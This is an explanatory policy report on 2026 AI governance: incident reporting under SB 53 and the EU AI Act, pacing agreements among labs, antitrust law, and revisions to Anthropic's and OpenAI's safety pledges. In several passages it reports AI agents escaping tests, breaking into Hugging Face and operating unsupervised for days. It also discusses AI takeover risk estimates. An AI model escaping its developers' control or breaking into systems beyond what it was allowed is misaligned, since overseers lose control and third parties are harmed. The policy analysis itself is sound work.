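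In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The allegation didn't stop the release. The dispute also gives labs a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

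SB 53's incident-reporting rules may not cover the kind of failure that worried people most in 2026. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition, such as the one covering a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

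The EU has gone further, but so far it has mainly requested information. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, who represents some of the developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

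One set of requests covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Those companies apparently hadn't filed even the required paperwork in the year before enforcement began. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself if the companies' answers are inadequate. The unit that would do this had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

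In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, and it sent more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Labs can report only the incidents they notice, so the reporting duty depends on how well they monitor their own models.

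*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response to the incidents. Their answers could provide the first evidence of what labs did differently, although the companies might have made the same changes without the Act. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which researchers and campaigners complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on the labs' own declarations. They want the EU to check claims about matters such as test results and computing power.

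In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The report relied on unnamed sources, and the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

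### Whether the AI Act covers tests

The companies may have a defence, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that experts therefore doubted whether the Act applied to the break-ins, although the exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions.

According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. People who spoke to Bloomberg also suggested that the break-ins could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

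If the official is right, labs would have a legal reason to isolate their tests better. But they would break the law only after an escape, so a lab that isolated a test badly would face no penalty if nothing escaped. If the experts are right, the Act may do little about harm from models that a lab never sells.

### Federal control over releases

No US federal law requires a lab to test a model before releasing it. In June 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something goes wrong (quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). In July, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill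 Switch' On Risky Systems*.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asks labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order says nothing in its testing section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

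The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Agencies also help choose the partners who get early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A lab could refuse to take part, but might then worry about how officials would use their other powers.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to AI Central's *Reauthorized*. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic showed that the same method worked on other companies' models.

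While that order was in force, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. The administration, whose review system wasn't yet finished, had asked it to, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI's main rival had just lost two models, which may have made the request hard to refuse.

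In both cases, the government took only days to change who could use a model. Officials based the order against Anthropic on export controls, so they didn't need an AI safety law. But there was no published testing standard that Anthropic could have met to prepare for the order. Orders like this may make labs careful not to offend the government without making their tests any better.

### Federal moves against state laws

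The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

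An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal pressure may have influenced state legislation without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

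Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act in May, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That law mainly concerned discrimination by systems that make decisions about people, such as hiring, so the change is weak evidence about frontier releases. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement in which it argued that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the commission had no authority to do this.

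In October the Justice Department merged its task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force focuses on criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI, but it also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits and advises on legislation.

Congress could override the state laws. A draft House bill in June would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, in exchange for federal duties on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would stop states from adding duties for developers on publishing risk information, outside audits and incident reporting.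 Most of SB 53 falls within those areas.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, so states could demand more from labs than Congress did. A lab that sells nationwide might then apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. The original version would have left states little power to strengthen SB 53 or copy it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

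## Whether rival labs can slow down together

Until Congress passes a common rule, the labs could try to slow down by agreement. In Gan's model, each lab picks a single speed and keeps to it, and one lab gains little by slowing down alone. Real labs watch each other and can change speed, so a lab might slow down because it expects its rivals to follow. They might follow because they expect it to speed up again if they don't.

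### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when such restraint could last without government help. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that people can currently handle, rises at a constant speed slower than racing. Disaster cannot happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, disaster can happen at any time, and the risk generally grows with the more capable firm's distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one firm exceeded the threshold.

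A firm that races increases its own profit at a faster rate than it reduces its rival's, so both firms earn more when both race than when neither does.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold. They can pace, advancing at rate g, or race. If they all race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they risk disaster. Fudenberg and Koh convert the rising danger into an equivalent constant hazard, h. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms do better by racing than they would if they all paced.

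A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it just as before. It will hold back against a rival that never slows only if h is above that figure. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Hazard from racing (h) | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
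| Above 1 | Only pacing |

In the pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader either stops at once to let it catch up or races a little further first. When the two are level, both pause until the threshold rises to their level, then advance at the speed it rises. But if the leader is already far above the threshold, it never stops, because its existing models would stay dangerous throughout a long pause and it would also lose growth. An agreement may therefore come too late to work.

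A leader's expectations about its rival matter most between the cutoffs. In one example, the leader is at the threshold, its rival is 0.1 units of capability behind, h is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3. By the model's formulas, slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.370 to the leader if both firms then pace and 0.340 if the rival races on, while never slowing is worth 0.345. The leader should therefore slow only if it trusts its rival to pace too. A credible agreement could create that trust even without the power to impose fines. The firms can also back the agreement with a threat to race forever if either breaks it.

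Rival labs can sustain a joint slowdown more easily when safety research moves faster and when the labs are more patient. But if the danger rises steadily as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety research, the labs may keep racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can advance capabilities.

Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate which of their model's three regions real labs are in. The model has two firms, while the United States alone has five labs. It also assumes that both firms agree on the danger, but a leader who thinks disaster is unlikely would race no matter what his rivals promised.

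### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh also add a lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it, to account for AI models that only their developer has seen. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can then race for a period of L before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival races in response.

With the same numbers, and assuming that the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as deployed models pass the threshold, keeping the agreement is worth 0.400 to each firm. Breaking it is worth the following:

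| Lag before the rival notices | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

Here the agreement survives only if the lag is at most about 0.61 times as long as a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Below the lower cutoff, the agreement fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag.

In the model, hidden capability is harmless until the firm deploys it. The Hugging Face breach, which mostly involved an unreleased AI model, contradicts this. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a firm that cheats by racing in secret risks a disaster sooner, which should deter it somewhat.

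Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each firm could shorten or remove the lag. To do that, the evaluators would have to report what unreleased models can do, and rivals would have to learn of it quickly.

### What the labs have promised

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. The signers didn't promise to slow their own work, and most couldn't have kept such a promise, because their employers set the schedule.

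In an essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that if slowing down gave labs "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, they could use the time to make a serious failure much less likely, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then common standards and limits among labs in democratic countries, and finally a deal with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

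Those evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). This is a strong check on whether a lab follows its own rules. It would do less to expose secret racing if the sensitive information included the abilities of unreleased models, which rivals would most need to know about.

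Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk endorsed Amodei's call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding capabilities while research continues would make matters worse, because labs could hide their progress for longer. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also supported the call. Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, and Trump rejected one.

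On 29 September, Trump got the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and Brockman for OpenAI, to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development. Under it, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to verify safety, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and argues that every signatory already had these controls.

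| Date | Who | Promise | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,386 lab employees | None; they asked the government to act | None |
| 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Embedded evaluators | None |
| 29 September | Six companies | Internal controls and outside audits | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic | A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Slight, and self-policed |

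Anthropic has done the most to carry out its promise, through its contract with Accenture, and has also delayed its own training. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach gave outsiders an unusual view of OpenAI, but it came before Altman's pledge and covered only one incident. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker noted, but it hadn't agreed to a speed limit.

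On 30 November, Amodei argued that voluntary measures weren't enough and that only a law would get every lab to comply. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The two companies hadn't settled on whether they wanted a cap on intelligence or a minimum wait between models. A lab could approach a cap at full speed, whereas a lab that observed every waiting period could eventually pass any level of intelligence.

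A joint promise to slow down can fail without anyone breaking it. In an earlier pledge, made in June, Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a promise that never has to be kept, because at least one rival will always refuse. OpenAI's charter makes a similarly conditional commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI decides whether a project meets those conditions.

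Labs cooperate when they have to give up little to do so. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an information-sharing arrangement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, and a pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. The three had also worked together that spring to stop Chinese groups copying their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Preventing copying protects the labs' sales, whereas a slowdown would put some of those sales at risk.

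### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Labs that agreed to delay their products might break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or simply to limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If two labs agreed to hold back their next models for three months, customers would have less to choose from, and a court could treat the deal as a limit on output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

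Labs that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because competitors can't excuse an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The labs' argument for a joint slowdown is similar. Customers who won a lawsuit could normally collect three times their losses, and executives who join a criminal cartel can go to prison.

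Labs face much less antitrust risk when they cooperate on safety itself. In 2014 federal officials said that companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to have antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* predicts similar treatment for labs that exchange incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques. Talks about release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation carry more antitrust risk.

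Amodei's idea of common standards falls between the two. Labs might agree, for instance, that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass certain alignment tests before they develop it further. As with an ordinary safety standard, each lab could still move as fast as it could pass the tests, but a standard nobody could meet for a year would work like a ban. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that a company that helps set the threshold gains influence over when competitors can release their models.

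The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, private plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Congress extended similar protection to standard-setting organisations in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. The Act also excludes most agreements that restrict what the partners sell or what other research they do. Two labs could therefore use it to study alignment together, but probably not to agree that neither will train larger models.

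Federal guidelines from 2000 presumed that a joint research venture was lawful if at least three independent rivals were able and willing to do similar research, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). A pacing agreement would have trouble meeting that test because it needs nearly every leading lab to join, leaving few rivals outside it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

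Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, answered that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more open. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he offered to meet any lab with a concern and said that the department was considering new guidance, but that nobody had yet asked for a meeting. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

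Officials have offered meetings and perhaps guidance, but no antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though several wanted the Justice Department to review specific proposals and say whether it would challenge them. A favourable letter from the department would help, but customers and states could still sue.

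The labs could avoid some of this antitrust risk by not making an agreement. Each may lawfully slow down on its own, even because it has seen a rival do so, and Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy requires nothing more. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all. But pacing without an agreement depends on knowing what rivals are doing, and directly sharing information about unreleased capabilities and release plans could look like cartel behavior. It would be legally safer for evaluators to publish their findings than for labs to brief each other in private.

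### Rivals who keep going

Even a lawful agreement among the American labs would leave other developers free to continue. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by about four months. This gap is shorter than Amodei's estimate of the lead over Chinese labs, perhaps because it compares only public models, while he may also be counting models the labs haven't released.

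If American labs slow down while an open-weight developer keeps its pace, the extra time they can gain before losing their lead equals the developer's lag, however much they slow down. Suppose the developer is four months behind. If the labs halve their speed, it catches up after eight months. The labs make four months' worth of progress in that time, so safety researchers gain four extra months. If the labs cut their speed by only a fifth, the developer catches up after 20 months, but the labs make 16 months' worth of progress, so the gain is again four months. It is also four months if the labs stop completely. Amodei wants a year or two of extra time, which is at least as long as the six to twelve months by which he thinks American labs lead Chinese ones.

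Before September, Amodei himself objected that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to enforce a deal. He now proposes slowing those who are behind as well, with tighter controls on chips, better protection against the theft of models, and measures to stop rivals from training on the answers of American models (distillation).

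Followers may also slow down without such measures, because they learn partly from the leaders' published methods and released products. If the open-weight developer's speed fell by a quarter when the American labs halved theirs, it would need 16 months to catch up, and safety researchers would gain eight months. The size of this effect is uncertain, but a developer with its own ideas and enough chips would slow down less than one that mostly copies.

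A pacing agreement can also survive a follower catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader deliberately lets its rival catch up so that both can then pace. The agreement fails only if the rival then keeps racing. A Chinese lab might have reasons to stop racing, since a disaster could hurt it too, but the Chinese and American governments have given each other little reason for trust. Even if the lab did stop, its pause couldn't undo an earlier open-weight release that turned out to be above the safety threshold.

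*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express, describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that separates two situations calling for different remedies. In the first, both sides would like to pause but each fears that the other won't, and verification could help. In the second, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the time to get ahead. According to the article, in the preprint's model the second situation ends if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is cut. The article also points out that Amodei's September essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

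Amodei compares a limit on AI's self-improvement to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Similarly, the 1963 test ban treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Evaluators embedded in the labs could tell what a data centre is doing, but China would have to let foreign inspectors into its labs and would presumably want its own inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

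## What leaders do when outside limits weaken

An agreement among labs would replace the pressure of rivalry with a different limit. Limits can also weaken without being replaced, which gives a lab's leaders more freedom. This can happen when a lab pulls far ahead of its rivals, relaxes its own safety pledges, or uses AI for work that once required people.

Leaders who blame rivals for short testing imply that they would spend more on safety if they faced less competition. Some critics expect them to pursue growth instead, because the people who run labs want to build powerful AI whether or not they have rivals. Others fear that leaders would use the freedom to gain power, perhaps even control of a country. Each prediction could be right about a different leader, just as the leaders in the example differ over whether they want one, three or ten weeks of testing.

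### Managers who no longer feared a takeover

Economists have measured what managers in other industries did when the threat of takeover weakened. Between 1985 and 1991, about 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, so managers had less reason to fear that a buyer would replace them. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used these laws to study manufacturing plants. Because the law that protects a company depends on where it is incorporated, not where its plants are, Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare plants whose owners were newly protected with plants in the same state whose owners were not.

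At the protected companies, wages rose, especially for white-collar staff, while productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan had estimated the wage increase at 1% to 2% in a 1999 paper. The companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. On average, these managers seem to have preferred an easier life to a bigger company. A lab leader with the same preferences would pay researchers well and start fewer training runs, which might unintentionally make the lab safer.

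Founders may want different things from the hired managers of manufacturing companies. Meta's shareholders can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, and the company's virtual reality division lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025. This is only one case, but it fits the growth prediction much better than the quiet-life prediction.

Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller used the same laws in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010) and found that protected companies' return on assets fell by about 0.6 percentage points on average. In the most concentrated fifth of industries, where a few firms had most of the sales, it fell by about 1.5 points. In the least concentrated fifth it hardly changed, presumably because competitors kept managers working even when shareholders couldn't.

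If this carries over to AI, a founder's protection from shareholders matters little until rivals fall behind, when it matters a great deal. But Giroud and Mueller measured competition by how concentrated sales were. Frontier AI would look uncompetitive on that measure because it has so few labs, even though a lab's lead lasts only months.

Both studies also depend on the laws having changed managers' behaviour. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry argued in 2018 that researchers had overlooked other takeover defences and important court rulings. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these, the conclusions of nine earlier studies of takeover laws changed substantially.

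Unlike those two studies, Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) measured safety. It covers 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits tended to be followed by more accidents and incidents, particularly at smaller airlines. This supports the view that companies spend more on safety when they can afford it, though poor management could cause both low profits and accidents.

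With its large cash reserves, Anthropic is more like a large airline, and Rose found a weaker link between profitability and safety among large airlines. Airlines also had to meet the same federal safety rules, knew a good deal about what caused crashes, and couldn't hide the crashes they had. An AI lab with money to spare has fewer rules to follow and knows less about which precautions work.

### Plans for using a lead

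A lead over competitors gives a lab time as well as money. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts AI safety plans by how much time and political will each needs. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, bases the risk figures on his personal estimates of the chance that AI takes over.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
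| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading lab, by using up its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside the lab does what it can | Little or none |
| E | Nobody, and hardly anyone is trying | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. In Plan C, the lab uses its lead to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety research, even if the handover is rough. If Amodei's estimate of the American labs' leads is right, the leading lab has barely enough time for the shortest version of Plan C.

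A lab also has to decide when to use its lead. A plan published by Redwood Research advises a hypothetical safety-minded lab to improve its models aggressively at first. The lab would put most of its safety resources into preparation, including extreme security and ways to get useful safety research out of AI. Once AI has made software research more than about three times as fast, the lab might automate further progress safely, join a long coordinated pause or shut itself down.

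A lab may gain by delaying a pause, because better models could make each month of safety work more productive. A lab with a six-month lead could do six months' worth of safety work by pausing now, or 18 months' worth by pausing once AI has tripled its researchers' output. But by then a rival may have caught up or stolen the model, and the lab has to survive whatever risks its better models bring in the meantime.

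This advice makes the safety prediction hard to test, because leaders race now whether or not they intend to use their lead for safety later. A public commitment would help to show which leaders intend to. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, which interviewed the researcher Ajeya Cotra in October 2025, labs say they will redirect AI labour to safety at the critical time, but none has committed to a particular fraction of it.

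### Whether any lab has used its lead for safety

Google was an early example of a leading lab acting cautiously. In 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the public, partly because of concerns about safety and accuracy. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to adjust how much risk it would accept, and Google released its chatbot Bard to the public that March. This sequence fits the claim that rivalry makes labs hurry. But Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, which a chatbot might have damaged, so being ahead had let it protect its business as well as its users.

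OpenAI also seems to have been ahead of its competitors when it tested GPT-4 at length, as does Anthropic when it held back Mythos. In the autumn, before the training delay, thezvi judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had given Anthropic "the clearly best offering" again after a weak third quarter.

All of these delays fall short of Plan C. Anthropic's six-week training delay is shorter than the plan's two-month minimum, and the roughly 100 people it moved to safety and security in November are about 2% of its staff. The company may be saving its effort for later, as Redwood's plan recommends. thezvi took Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later it delayed training on its own, so its leaders were willing to do a little more than they had told investors.

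OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models without a large lead. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On Epoch's trend, 11 days of progress is about a fifth of that month's gap between the top two models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Close rivals evidently don't prevent short pauses after an incident, but nobody has yet tested whether they prevent long ones.

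### Anthropic's promise to pause

Most AI safety laws are too new for governments to have loosened them much, apart from federal pressure on state laws. The labs have changed their own pledges several times.

Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind was never quite unconditional. Its first safety policy, from September 2023, made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as one caused by a reckless rogue state. The October 2024 version kept what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and Anthropic would add little to the risk.

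In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its third level of safeguards, which no longer had to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that level. Anthropic said the main dangers at that level didn't depend on theft by the few employees capable of it. That reason may be sound, but Anthropic loosened the rule just before first having to meet it.

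In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise, citing the collective action problem. But it also wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful labs pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Its leaders loosened the pledge because they expected the promise to become too costly, and no rival had yet put them in that position. The July 2026 version keeps the new clause:

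| Situation | What Anthropic promises for its most capable models |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every close rival can make such an argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
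| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close race in which some rival is careless | No delay |

The last row follows from what the policy leaves out rather than what it states, and it describes the situation that worries people most. With leads this short, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no other lab is close.

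The promises to delay also cover only what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress and to be accelerating it further. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, so the first test was some way from being met. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which brings the second test closer to being met, but that estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

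Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and admits that making it precise has been hard. In July it specified that a model doesn't qualify if AI is only making up for a slowdown from other causes. The company therefore decides whether a rival is close, whether its lead is significant and whether the promise applies.

In return, Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models, and the trust that elects most of its directors can demand an outside review of those reports. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Its leaders could already pause without this clarification, and it doesn't require them to.

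Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and ambitious public goals work better. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company has abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the labs caused the race themselves by stalling regulation instead of turning their voluntary promises into law.

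The change could also make it harder for labs to slow down together, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down can depend on trust between labs. Rivals that saw Anthropic drop one promise have less reason to rely on its next one.

But dropping the promise didn't immediately make Anthropic less careful. The company was holding back Mythos that same month. Either the promise had not been the reason for its caution, or its leaders expected the promise to become a problem only with later models.

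### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI rates what a model can do, and can release one with "High" capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The change is smaller than it may seem, because the 2023 rating already allowed for safeguards.

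The new version also added a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

OpenAI presents the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but a lab could meet it with safeguards barely better than its most careless rival's. The first condition also works badly if several labs rely on it. If each of five labs adds half a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each may call its own share small, but together they add about 2.5 points.

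The two policies have different effects when a lab doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it can relax its own safeguards, so uncertainty favours caution. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if there is evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful, so uncertainty favours speed. Outside evaluators could reduce the uncertainty at both labs, which might make OpenAI's clause easier to use and Anthropic's promise harder to avoid.

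Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework and adding monitoring and earlier safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical" capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave Astra that rating in cybersecurity but still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI said Astra needed stronger safeguards, so it wasn't using rivals as a reason to relax them.

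A lab can also loosen a pledge by interpreting it narrowly. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that the disputed safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to meet that condition, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

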